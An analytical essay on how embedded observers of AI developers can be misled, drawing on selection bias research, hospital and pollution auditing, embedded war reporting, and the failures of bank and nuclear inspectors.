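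Selection matters more in large sets of records, because a random draw from a large population keeps the correlation *r* much closer to zero. Using a survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of only −0.005 between answering and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. By the same arithmetic, a developer that released 1 per cent of its agent logs, and held back a slightly larger share of the bad ones, could give an observer millions of records that were no more informative than about 400 chosen at random.

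An observer can't calculate the correlation *r* from the sample alone, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out. Researchers can estimate it for Covid-19 vaccination surveys because they have benchmark data on how many people were vaccinated. An observer who has seen four of 40 teams has no benchmark for the other 36. The correlation also differs from practice to practice. A developer that offers the teams with the most spare time may give a flattering picture of how fast engineers answer alarms, but a fair one of how well they protect passwords.

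Meng's formula has limits too. *Big data, big problems* (2021) replies to researchers who had used it to criticise two large vaccination surveys. The paper objects that the formula leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias and doesn't help to judge whether a survey can track trends. The second point could matter to an observer who returns every year to the same four favoured teams. The teams' average would overstate the whole organisation's practice each time, but if the bias stayed constant, the observer could still see practice getting worse.

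When deficiencies are rare, letting a developer choose which teams are visited can make the visits useless. Seven random visits had a 55 per cent chance of including at least one of the invented developer's four deficient teams. If the developer picks seven careful teams, the chance is zero. If a reader expects a developer to show seven careful teams whether or not it has any deficient ones, seven good reports should not change their mind about whether it does.

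### Early sites in energy-saving trials

Selection bias can arise even when nobody is trying to make the results look better. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied 111 randomised trials in which the American company Opower sent households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The trials covered 8.6 million households at 58 electric utilities.

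Allcott used detailed data from 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101. He adjusted for differences between the households in two standard ways, which gave predictions of about 1.7 and 1.9 per cent, but the true average was 1.26 per cent. The predictions were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high, or about a third and a half above the true average. In a national programme, they would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

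These figures also show roughly how large *r* can be in practice. The first ten sites saved about 1.7 per cent, while all 111 averaged 1.31 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points between sites. Meng's formula then gives an *r* of about 0.28, close to the 0.3 in the example above. This is about three times what a random draw of ten sites would typically produce.

Several ordinary decisions made the early sites unusual. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded to it more. Many utilities began with their heaviest users, who had more to save, and added other customers later. Investor-owned utilities were slower to join and tended to get smaller savings.

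Knowing more about the households did not solve the problem. One of the two adjustments made the prediction worse, because the later sites had more homes with electric heating, and such homes had saved more at the early sites. Across the 101 later sites, predicted savings did not correlate with actual savings.

The first teams at an AI developer to welcome an observer may differ from the rest in similar ways. Their managers may like working with outsiders, or have tidy records because they have already been through a review. Adjusting for team size and budget would not remove these differences. The bias could also go the other way. Allcott notes that organisations willing to test a new programme may already have many good ones, so another adds little. Similarly, a troubled team might invite an observer because it wants help.

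Developers may choose whether to accept observers at all, as well as which teams the observers see. Allcott describes two large trials of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. The trials accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After they found the operation fairly effective, its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. If the developers that accept embedded observers are the more careful ones, good reports on them are little evidence about the developers that refuse.

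### What people do while someone watches

Meng's formula applies only if the recorded values can be trusted. If every team scores ten points higher while an observer is present, a random sample will overestimate the mean score by ten points on average, and so will visiting all 40 teams. Selection bias would be an additional error.

Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of this effect, because sensors can record what staff do when no inspector is there. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) used an electronic system that logged every use of soap and hand rub in two units of a teaching hospital for eight months and tracked the hospital's hand-hygiene auditors. Staff used dispensers that an auditor could see 3.75 times an hour per dispenser, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of the auditor's sight at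 the same moment and 1.07 times for the visible dispensers in the previous week.

In the last few minutes before the auditors arrived, the rate was only 1.50, which suggests that the increase was not due to their turning up at busy times. The increase occurred in the hallways, with no significant change inside patients' rooms. The study covered only two units and counted how often staff cleaned their hands, but did not measure how often they should have. An auditor who stood in the hallway would still have had a poor idea of what happened there on other days.

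Studies of hand hygiene compliance also find large differences between when staff are openly observed and when they are not. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites gaps of 7 to 16 percentage points between open and covert observation before 2009, and 30 to 34 points after hospitals got a new standard that year. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that staff in a São Paulo intensive care unit complied about 65 per cent of the time by a human observer's count, and 71 per cent by a sensor's count of the same period. With no human observer present, compliance was 40 per cent.

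Inspections may also affect whether patients survive. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, against 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 800 admissions.

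At major teaching hospitals the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that run from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. But when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real dates showed a larger fall in deaths than 99.5 per cent of the shuffled ones.

It is unclear what the hospitals did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in *C. difficile* infections, deaths after cardiac arrest or two measures of patient safety. The researchers said that identifying the changes in behaviour would take further work, according to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*. AcademyHealth notes that the study is observational and doesn't prove that inspections saved lives, though their nearly random timing makes this more plausible.

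The improvement in mortality disappeared after the inspections. Vaisman, Bannerman, Matelski and colleagues (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, similarly found that auditors affected hand hygiene only for a limited time. An observer who sees good practice therefore can't assume it will continue after they leave.

None of these studies followed an observer who stayed with one group for months, as Apollo Research plans to do at OpenAI. Engineers may get used to the observer and return to their normal habits, or they may remain careful about what they say. The effect probably also depends on how easily people can change what they are doing. An engineer can answer an alarm faster as soon as an observer arrives, but can't quickly add monitoring to agents that have run without it for a year.

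Records from before a visit can help measure how much the visit changes behaviour. An observer could compare how quickly engineers answered alarms during the visit and in the month before anyone announced it. This may not need much data. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring* reports that ten observation periods over five weeks, in an intensive care unit with connected hand-sanitiser dispensers, were enough for a statistically significant result. The comparison would fail if the team changed its staff or software between the two periods.

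### Who pays the auditor

Even if an auditor sees a typical site on a typical day, they may not report it honestly. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether different incentives would make auditors report more honestly. Under the existing system, factories likely to pollute heavily needed a yearly environmental audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the state regulator at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the factories stayed under the existing system. At the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks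 and without warning. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also earned more.

Under the existing system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 93 per cent of factories as compliant for soot and dust from boilers, but repeat measurements found 59 per cent over the limit. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of a proper one, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

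The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Six months after the last audit, factories under the new rules also emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average than the others, mainly because the dirtiest ones improved. Part of this difference comes from a few factories under the old rules with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

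The reduction in false reports came from the change in auditors' incentives, not from which factories they visited. The researchers divided a single list of factories at random, so the two groups were similar, and they compared the auditors' figures with repeat measurements at the same sites. The reduction also wasn't simply a result of better auditors choosing to work under the new rules, because firms that audited factories in both groups were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. A stricter test, which compared those firms' figures with the repeat measurements, found an effect in the same direction, but it was less precise and the result could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

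Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, because reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped when the bonus began. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business even if some measurements were repeated.

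Gujarat's formal safeguards had not been enough before the experiment. The state already barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could withdraw the licence of a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Under the new rules, factories still knew the date of each audit in advance and could run their filters or burn less fuel that day.

The researchers warn that their results may not apply in other industries. Pollution is also easier to check than most safety practice, because a second team can measure the same chimney a few days later but can't observe a release meeting that has already happened. But the conflict of interest is similar when a developer selects and pays its evaluator, as Anthropic does with Accenture. Paying the evaluator from a central fund could lead it to report more honestly on one team, but it would not make that team typical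 of the others.

### When the organisation has good reason to select

Choosing teams by judgement can be better than choosing them at random when some pose much greater risks than others. Allcott similarly notes that starting the energy programme with the most responsive customers made sense because it saved the most energy for the money. The mistake was to use their savings to predict everyone else's.

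Gujarat also selected factories by risk. The state sorted them by what they made, how much wastewater they produced and where it went, and required the worst potential polluters to be audited by an engineering college or similar institution. An AI developer could likewise send observers first to the teams whose failures would do the most harm. If the conclusion covers only those teams and the observer sees all of them, *f* is 1 and Meng's formula gives an error of zero.

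Such a choice is misleading if someone treats the average of the high-risk teams as the average for the whole company, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. Practice might be worse in those teams because the work is new and rushed. A correlation of −0.3 in the earlier example would make the estimate 13.5 points too low. Or the company might give its riskiest work to its most careful people, which would make the estimate too high.

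A company can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A description of how it guards its model weights could help someone steal them, and customer contracts may forbid it to share customer data. But a legitimate reason for keeping observers away from a team does not reduce the error in their judgement of the whole organisation, which depends on how that team differs from the others.

If a developer had 36 open teams that averaged 72 points and four secret teams that averaged 52, its overall average would be 70. An observer who saw only the open teams, and all of them, would overestimate that average by just two points. But if the secret teams were also the only ones running agents unmonitored, the observer would miss every serious deficiency in the company.

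The Opower study suggests a compromise. Contracts prevented Opower from sharing household data from many of its later partners, but it gave Allcott the average saving, its margin of error and a few other figures for all 111 sites. This was enough to show that the first ten sites were unusual. A developer could keep a secret project's code and purpose to itself, but disclose that the project exists, how many agents it runs and what share of them have a monitor. Opower's analysts calculated the savings using procedures and code agreed with Allcott. An observer would want at least that much control over a developer's figures.

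### What makes a selection defensible

A selection is easier to defend if the observer makes it. The observer needs a complete list of teams to choose from, and the developer can still object to a particular team for security reasons. If the developer refuses three of the ten teams requested, the observer can report this and readers can take it into account. Outsiders wouldn't know about those three teams if the developer had offered only the other seven itself.

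The developer or a regulator can also choose teams using a rule that it publishes before the observation begins. "Every team whose agents can reach the internet" is a good rule, because an outsider with the list can work out which teams belong and notice if one is missing. "Teams that reflect our safety culture" would let the developer choose any team it liked. A published rule also helps readers judge how far the findings extend, because it shows what kind of teams the observer did not see.

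Neither approach removes all bias. Observers may prefer teams that are pleasant to work with, much as reporters may come to sympathise with the soldiers who host them. An organisation can also arrange to fall outside a rule. In Gujarat, some dye makers needed an audit only if they produced at least 25,000 litres of waste water a day, so a factory slightly above that level had a reason to report less.

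People may also ignore the rule. Gujarat could close a factory that failed to submit its audit, or cut off its water and electricity, yet in each year of the experiment about three in ten of the selected factories submitted none. Some said they weren't eligible, and a few had closed. Because the researchers had a list of the selected factories, they could count the missing audits and test whether these had distorted the results.

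## What did embedding reporters in military units show?

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, about 600 journalists lived and travelled with military units for weeks. These "embeds" came to know their own unit well but saw little beyond it, much like an observer inside one team at an AI developer. Many other journalists covered the war from outside the units, so researchers could compare the two groups' reporting.

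### How the programme worked

Under the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance (PAG) on Embedding Media* (2003), the Pentagon decided how many places each news organisation received, and the organisation chose the reporters. According to The Nation's *In Bed With the Pentagon*, officials had spent months studying news outlets' markets and circulations. Arab News (2003) reported a month before the invasion that the Pentagon also assigned the places to particular combat units.

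Embedded reporters ate, slept and travelled with their unit and could not use their own vehicles. A Pentagon spokesman said a reporter "embeds for life", meaning they could not switch to another unit. Some still moved between units. David Zucchino of the Los Angeles Times spent seven weeks with half a dozen units, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Media's Iraq War*.

Each embedded reporter signed ground rules. These barred reporting on future operations, exact troop numbers and the rules for opening fire, and put all interviews with soldiers on the record. A reporter who broke the rules could lose their place. But the guidance said the rules were not meant to suppress embarrassing or negative information, and the military would not generally review reports before publication. A commander could offer access to especially sensitive material in return for a security review, but the reporter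 was free to refuse the offer.

"Controlling the Media in Iraq", a *Contexts* article on research by the sociologist Andrew Lindner, describes stricter terms, with prior review of all reports and a constant military escort. This contradicts the written guidance, which left escorts to the unit commander's discretion, though practice may have differed in some units.

Embedded reporters watched the fighting itself in 2003, and saw far more than reporters had in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1991, the military relied on press pools, in which a few selected journalists gathered material for the rest. Some of them toured battlefields with military minders only after the fighting had ended and the bodies had been removed.

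### Accurate reports and a misleading impression

The Project for Excellence in Journalism's *Embedded Reporters* analysed 40.5 hours of news from five American television networks, broadcast on three of the first six days of the war, and found 108 reports by embedded reporters. In 94 per cent of these, factual statements outnumbered analysis, opinion and commentary. Combat or its results was the main subject of 41 per cent. But 61 per cent of the reports were live and unedited, and in 77 per cent the reporter was the only person viewers heard.

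The analysts did not compare embedded reporters with others, so their figures cannot show what embedding changed. But one of their examples shows how a narrow view can mislead. On 22 March an NBC embed reported that Iraqi soldiers had surrendered to the marines he was travelling with. The story ran near the top of the evening news and left the impression that Iraqi troops were surrendering widely without a fight. A day later, the news was that resistance was stronger than expected. The soldiers had surrendered, but this was poor evidence about the rest of the Iraqi army.

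### Seeing only what the unit sees

Embedding could affect reporters' work by limiting what they saw, making them rely on soldiers for information and safety, or leading them to identify with the soldiers. Lindner's research provides the best evidence on what embeds saw. He and two assistants collected 742 articles by 156 reporters, taking up to five from each English-language print reporter in Iraq during the first six weeks of the war. They recorded what each article covered and whom it used as a source, rather than judging its tone.

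Only 12 per cent of articles by embedded reporters mentioned civilian deaths, compared with 30 per cent of those by independent reporters, who could travel freely, and half of those by reporters based in Baghdad. Embedded reporters used Iraqis as sources in 41 per cent of their articles and independent reporters in 73 per cent, according to PR Watch's *In Iraq, Reporters Quote the GIs That Embed Them*. Independent reporters still covered combat and troop movements nearly as often as embedded reporters did.

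Lindner thinks that restricted movement explains this pattern better than sympathy for the soldiers. One embed, George Wilson of National Journal, compared himself to the second dog in a sled team, unable to leave the traces and explore "without losing your spot on the moving team". The Baghdad reporters' coverage supports this explanation because it was just as narrow in the other direction. They wrote a great deal about bombing and civilians, as one would expect of people living in a bombarded city, whatever their sympathies.

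The comparison has weaknesses. News organisations decided where to send their reporters, and those that wanted stories about soldiers had good reason to embed someone. Independent reporting was also expensive, so it came mostly from wire services and national newspapers such as the New York Times, which may have sent more experienced reporters or given them more space. Some of the difference between embedded and independent reporters could therefore be due to their employers. Comparing embedded and independent reporters from the same newspaper would help.

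Two other studies measured *episodic framing*, which is how much a story concentrates on particular people and events rather than their wider context. *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues) rated articles from four large American newspapers on a five-point scale. Embedded reporters' articles averaged 4.56, and other reporters' averaged 2.82. *A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage of the U.S. Invasion* (Haigh, Pfau and colleagues, 2006) covered a longer period and found a smaller gap, 4.42 against 3.29 on a seven-point scale. Both results fit the idea that reporters write about what they see around them.

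### Relying on the unit

Reporters who can't leave a unit also have few people to ask about what they are seeing. In Mother Jones' *The Inside Take* (2003), a former embed says his information came from what he saw and from American commanders. Lindner found that 93 per cent of embeds' articles used a soldier as a source, compared with 43 per cent of independent reporters' articles.

Embeds sometimes got even their context from the military. Third Infantry Division's *Lessons Learned* (2003) describes how the division's commanders gave embeds a broad overview of the plan two days before the ground war, so that reporters would understand what they saw and avoid giving away the division's intentions. The briefing probably improved the reports, but embeds had few ways of checking it. An observer at an AI developer is in a similar position if their only account of how other teams work comes from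 the managers of the team they are visiting.

Embeds also depended on soldiers for food, transport and protection. None of these studies separates the effect of that dependence from the effect of a restricted view. Haigh and colleagues mention that some reporters outside the programme travelled with units and had the same access as embeds. Comparing these reporters with embeds would have shown whether formal embedding mattered when access was the same, but the researchers grouped them with all the other non-embedded reporters.

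### Identifying with the soldiers

Before the Iraq war, critics predicted that embedded reporters would come to see it from the soldiers' side. According to American Journalism Review, the reporters often said "we" on television when describing the advance on Baghdad. Researchers have looked for signs that reporters identified with the soldiers mainly in the tone of their reports.

Pfau and colleagues rated how favourable 271 articles were to the military, on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. Articles by embedded reporters averaged 4.27 and those by other reporters 3.42. Part of this gap may reflect differences between wars. Only 120 of all the articles were about Iraq, so at least 25 of the 145 by non-embedded reporters must have been about the earlier wars in Afghanistan or the Gulf, which the researchers also studied. They nevertheless present the result as a comparison of coverage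 of the Iraq invasion.

Haigh and colleagues avoided this problem by using only articles about Iraq, from three weeks of the invasion and three weeks of the later occupation. The gap in tone was smaller, with averages of 4.48 for embedded reporters and 4.13 for others. Embedding accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. Both averages are close to neutral, far from the propaganda some critics had feared.

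In both studies, the people who rated the articles worked in public affairs for the Department of Defense. Pfau and colleagues argue that any bias would have affected the ratings of embedded and other reporters alike. This is less convincing because the same people also worked out from each article whether its author was embedded, so they knew which reporters they were rating.

Embedding had a similarly modest effect on television coverage. Aday, Livingston and Hebert (2005) compared several networks and, by Contexts' account, found a supportive tone among 9 per cent of embedded reporters and 5.6 per cent of others. Julia Fox and Byungho Park of Indiana University examined CNN's reporting from the first days of the war, combining parts of it into a single 16-hour day (Indiana Daily Student, *Report studies journalists covering the war in Iraq*, 2006). Embeds used personal pronouns more often,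 but the researchers judged their reports "void of personal values and ideologies", according to PR Watch's *Embedded Reporters' Pronouns Aren't the Problem*. However, counting pronouns can't show whose point of view a report leaves out.

Even a clear difference in tone would not prove that reporters had come to identify with their unit. An embed is more likely to be there when soldiers give water to a thirsty family, which makes a favourable story whoever writes it. If the soldiers an embed quotes are optimistic, the article will probably sound optimistic too. To isolate the effect of identification, researchers would need to compare embeds with outsiders writing about the same events, or compare the same embed's reports from early and late in a stay. Haigh and colleagues found that the gap was no wider during the occupation than during the invasion, but they did not measure how long each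 reporter had been with a unit.

The evidence that embedding restricted what reporters saw is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made them identify with their units. This matters when choosing a remedy. Moving observers between teams every few months might stop them from growing too close to their hosts, which also worries bank regulators who use resident examiners. But it would not let them see parts of the organisation that none of them can visit.

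### The case for embedding

Defenders of the programme point to what reporters could learn only by being there. In April 2003, American soldiers fired on a car carrying 13 Iraqi civilians. The Pentagon said the driver had ignored shouts and warning shots, and that seven people had died. William Branigin of the Washington Post, who was embedded with the Third Infantry Division, had seen the shooting, so he could report on it faster and with more authority than any outsider. American Journalism Review gives his report as an example of embeds contradicting the official account.

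*Assessment of the DoD Embedded Media Program* (Wright, 2004) lists timely, accurate and independent reporting among the programme's strengths. It draws on interviews with 244 people, including commanders, editors and embedded reporters, but the Pentagon commissioned it and many interviewees had taken part in the programme. It also recommends revising the policy of embedding reporters for life. *'The Best Covered War in History'*, a thesis on the invasion, argues that hundreds of first-hand accounts are valuable to historians, who can read them together.

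Editors could in principle have done the same at the time by comparing embeds' reports with those from Baghdad, Washington and independent reporters. Then it would not have mattered much that each embed saw only a small part of the war.

### Did editors combine the accounts?

Some news programmes combined embeds' material with other reporting. On 24 March, ABC's evening news used pictures and short clips from embeds in a report by its Pentagon correspondent, then added two brief embed reports. CNN's early evening programme that night ran six embed reports separately, averaging more than 100 seconds each. ABC's viewers got more context, although both the Pentagon and the embeds were describing the war from the American side. CBS and PBS also carried telephone reports from a New York Times correspondent in Baghdad.

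Newspapers varied just as much. In Lindner's sample, the Washington Post took 55 per cent of its articles from embeds, 29 per cent from independents and 15 per cent from reporters in Baghdad, according to Penn State's *Embedded reporting influences war coverage, study shows*. All of USA Today's articles came from embeds, so its readers could not have found the missing viewpoints by reading the paper more carefully.

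Across all the newspapers, embeds made up 64 per cent of the reporters and wrote 71 per cent of the articles that reached a front page. If each group's share of the articles matched its share of the reporters, between 18 and 26 per cent of all the articles mentioned civilian deaths, compared with 12 per cent of the embeds' articles. The other reporters therefore broadened the coverage, but embeds still dominated it. Nobody can say how often a fair account of the invasion should have mentioned civilian deaths, so there is no correct percentage to compare these figures with.

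A second viewpoint can also leave disputes unsettled. In Nieman Reports' *Eroding Freedoms*, a reporter recalls that journalists in Iraq could visit the scene of a shooting and question witnesses instead of relying on the military's version, but that the witnesses often disagreed and some had invented their accounts.

### What carries over to observers of AI developers

Spreading 600 reporters over many units made the peculiarities of any one unit matter less. But the Pentagon offered places only with its own side's forces, so another 600 embeds would still have left Iraqi civilians largely out of view. Similarly, a developer could put an observer in each of its safety teams, and they still might not hear from the contractors who test its models or from a company whose systems its agents had broken into.

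The independent reporters' main advantage was that they could choose where to go next. Embedded reporters without their own vehicles lacked that freedom, as does an assessor at OpenAI who may talk only to pre-approved employees. An assessor might learn more by following a lead into another team than by spending another month with the first one.

Hosts can also influence who observes them. In 2003 news organisations chose which reporters to embed. But according to *Embedded journalism*, the former army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning wrote that military officials in Iraq used vetting in 2009 and 2010 to keep out reporters likely to be critical. This is one person's allegation, but a developer that approves each member of an assessor's team could exclude likely critics in the same way.

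First-hand detail may also make readers too trusting. Military staff who rated articles for Haigh and colleagues judged embedded reporters' articles more authoritative than others (5.24 versus 4.76 on a seven-point scale), even though those articles gave less context. Other readers might have disagreed. Still, an assessor's vivid description of one careful team could easily persuade readers that they know how the whole company works.

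These effects are unlikely to be the same size in AI evaluation. Reporters under fire depended on the soldiers beside them for their lives, and no AI evaluator depends on engineers in that way. Reporters also had no agreed criteria for judging a unit, whereas an assessor can check whether a monitor ran when the developer's policy required it. Reporters had no right to the military's records, so they could not check what happened in units they never visited, but an assessor with access to a developer's logs can examine work by teams they have never met. Most of the television embeds' reports went out live, while an assessor with several months can return to a puzzling result before publishing.

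Embedded reporters did have one advantage over some assessors, because they could publish a soldier's account the same day as long as it broke none of the ground rules. They did not need corroboration or the organisation's confirmation, as Apollo Research does at OpenAI.

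## What have resident inspectors and site audits caught and missed?

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have much better access than the reporters embedded in Iraq had. They can work inside one organisation for years, read its records and question its staff. Even so, they have sometimes overlooked serious problems, or noticed them and done too little.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company argues that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangers before they reach the public. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

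### How resident bank examiners work

The US Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each large bank it supervises. The team meets the bank's managers regularly, reads their internal risk reports and examines particular subjects in depth. When it finds a problem, it issues a formal finding that the bank has to address. It also rates the bank every year, and a bad rating can lead to enforcement.

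Bank regulators rotate examiners to keep them from growing too close to the banks they examine. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally reassigns the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years.

A team that works in only one bank can't easily tell whether what it sees there is normal, so the Federal Reserve also runs "horizontal" examinations, in which examiners review the same subject in the same way at several banks. It does this every year for capital, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and cybersecurity. A committee also compares banks' ratings at least once a year.

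METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle make similar comparisons. But Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, and that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. The isolation protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder to learn whether a practice at one developer is unusual.

METR can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to fix anything, whereas bank examiners can demand changes but normally keep their findings confidential.

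Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank supervision counts against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and "decades of examined process". He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Silicon Valley Bank, which was much smaller than the largest American banks, had 15 full-time supervisors at the end of 2022, ten weeks before it failed.

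### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology companies and grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Many deposits were too large for the government's insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed it.

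The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. Michael Barr, then in charge of supervision, wrote in the review's covering letter that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) says that the reviewers had not supervised the bank directly and had full access to the records, but warns that they wrote quickly and with the benefit of hindsight.

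The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* separates what supervisors failed to appreciate from what they found but did not get the bank to fix. Until 2021, supervisors underestimated the danger of the bank's rapid growth and unusual customers. They rated its management satisfactory and its liquidity strong every year from 2017 to 2021, despite repeatedly noting weak risk management.

Part of the explanation is that supervision did not keep up with the bank's growth. The bank was classed as a regional bank until February 2021, when its assets passed $100 billion. Its examiners generally came from a pool that dealt with small and regional banks, and some may have lacked experience with larger ones. They also spent less time on the bank each year from 2017 to 2020, although it was growing quickly.

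The larger team that took over in 2021 issued six findings about liquidity that November, 16 months before the bank failed. They included weaknesses in the bank's stress tests and emergency plans. Supervisors also noted problems with how the bank managed interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022.

In autumn 2021 the new team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but supervisors decided they lacked enough evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. They issued the lower rating in August 2022, after another examination. That rating should normally have led to an enforcement agreement, but officials were still drafting it when the bank failed almost seven months later.

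Here the new team started from the old rating, and its members felt they needed strong evidence to change it, even though one reason to rotate examiners is that a new team can bring a fresh view. An evaluator who takes over a colleague's work at an AI developer could have the same difficulty, especially if the colleague has already published a favourable report.

One critic argued in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had concentrated on processes, governance and immaterial risks. The 31 findings still open when the bank failed give this some support. Thirteen concerned computer systems, data or information security, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. But the six liquidity findings were also among the 31, so the supervisors had not ignored the bank's main weakness. In December 2022, the team told senior officials that liquidity would be the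 bank's greatest exposure in a recession.

The Federal Reserve's internal checks on its supervisors did not catch the delay either. Its Board rates the regional Reserve Banks, which supervise banks day to day. For 2022, it rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of large banks "Strong", and Board staff praised the "superior ability" of the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank. Those staff had helped to decide Silicon Valley Bank's ratings, so they were partly judging their own work.

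Better access would have done little to solve these later problems. The Federal Reserve calls the team "dedicated" rather than resident, but the supervisors would not have finished the enforcement agreement any sooner by working inside the bank. They had no deadline for acting on what they knew.

### Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. They found a hole the size of a pineapple beside it. Boric acid, which the plant added to its cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through the crack and corroded through about 17 centimetres of steel.

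Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's cooling water, and it wasn't designed to do so. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

The corrosion had probably gone on for years. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concludes that by spring 2000 the resident inspectors had most, if not all, of the information they needed to discover it:

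- Cooling water was leaking inside the reactor building, and the plant could not find the source.
- Boric acid kept clogging the building's air coolers. Staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002 while the reactor was running.
- Filters on the radiation monitors, which staff used to replace once a month, sometimes needed replacing every day. From May 1999 they collected a reddish-brown dust that turned out to contain rust.
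- The plant had found boric acid on the reactor lid in three refuelling shutdowns in a row.

Each sign had a plausible innocent explanation. For example, plant staff blamed leaking joints above the lid, which had caused trouble before. They inspected those joints in 1999 and found no leaks, but continued to blame them, and the NRC did not question this closely enough.

During the shutdown in 2000, the senior resident inspector learned of boric acid on the lid but did not follow it up or tell his supervisor. He later remembered an insignificant amount of white crystals, but one of the plant's reports described about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits and included photographs. He was not sure which report he had read. He had reviewed the plant's programme for controlling acid corrosion the year before and thought well of it, so he expected the staff to deal with the problem.

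GAO found that the inspectors did not know these signs could point to a serious danger. The NRC's certification for inspectors included no specific training on this kind of corrosion. Their supervisor's judgement also contributed. He knew about the leak and recorded its symptoms in his logbook for about three years, but thought it too minor to investigate further, partly because it stayed below the limit in the plant's licence.

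Evidence also disappeared as it moved up the organisation. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed the leak. The NRC assessed the plant using a table of issues taken from such reports, but only two entries came from these five, and both praised the plant without mentioning the rust. In 2001, a team checking how the plant handled its problems used one-line summaries to choose what to examine. The summary of the report with the photographs mentioned a leak but not its colour or quantity, and the team passed over that report.

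The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so it gave priority to more troubled plants. Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector for about a year from November 1998. In 1999 it received 1,422 hours of inspection, compared with an average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites in the region. With fewer hours, inspectors were less likely to find evidence that the good rating was wrong. The same could happen at an AI developer that lets observers choose which teams to examine based on past performance.

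The discovery eventually came about because the Oconee plant in South Carolina found severe cracks in similar tubes in spring 2001. The NRC then asked plants at risk to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling in spring 2002. The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. GAO found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted.

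So inspectors who had spent years at one plant missed what a comparison between plants revealed. The resident inspectors could still have found the hole earlier if one of them had connected the signs or pressed the plant for a better explanation.

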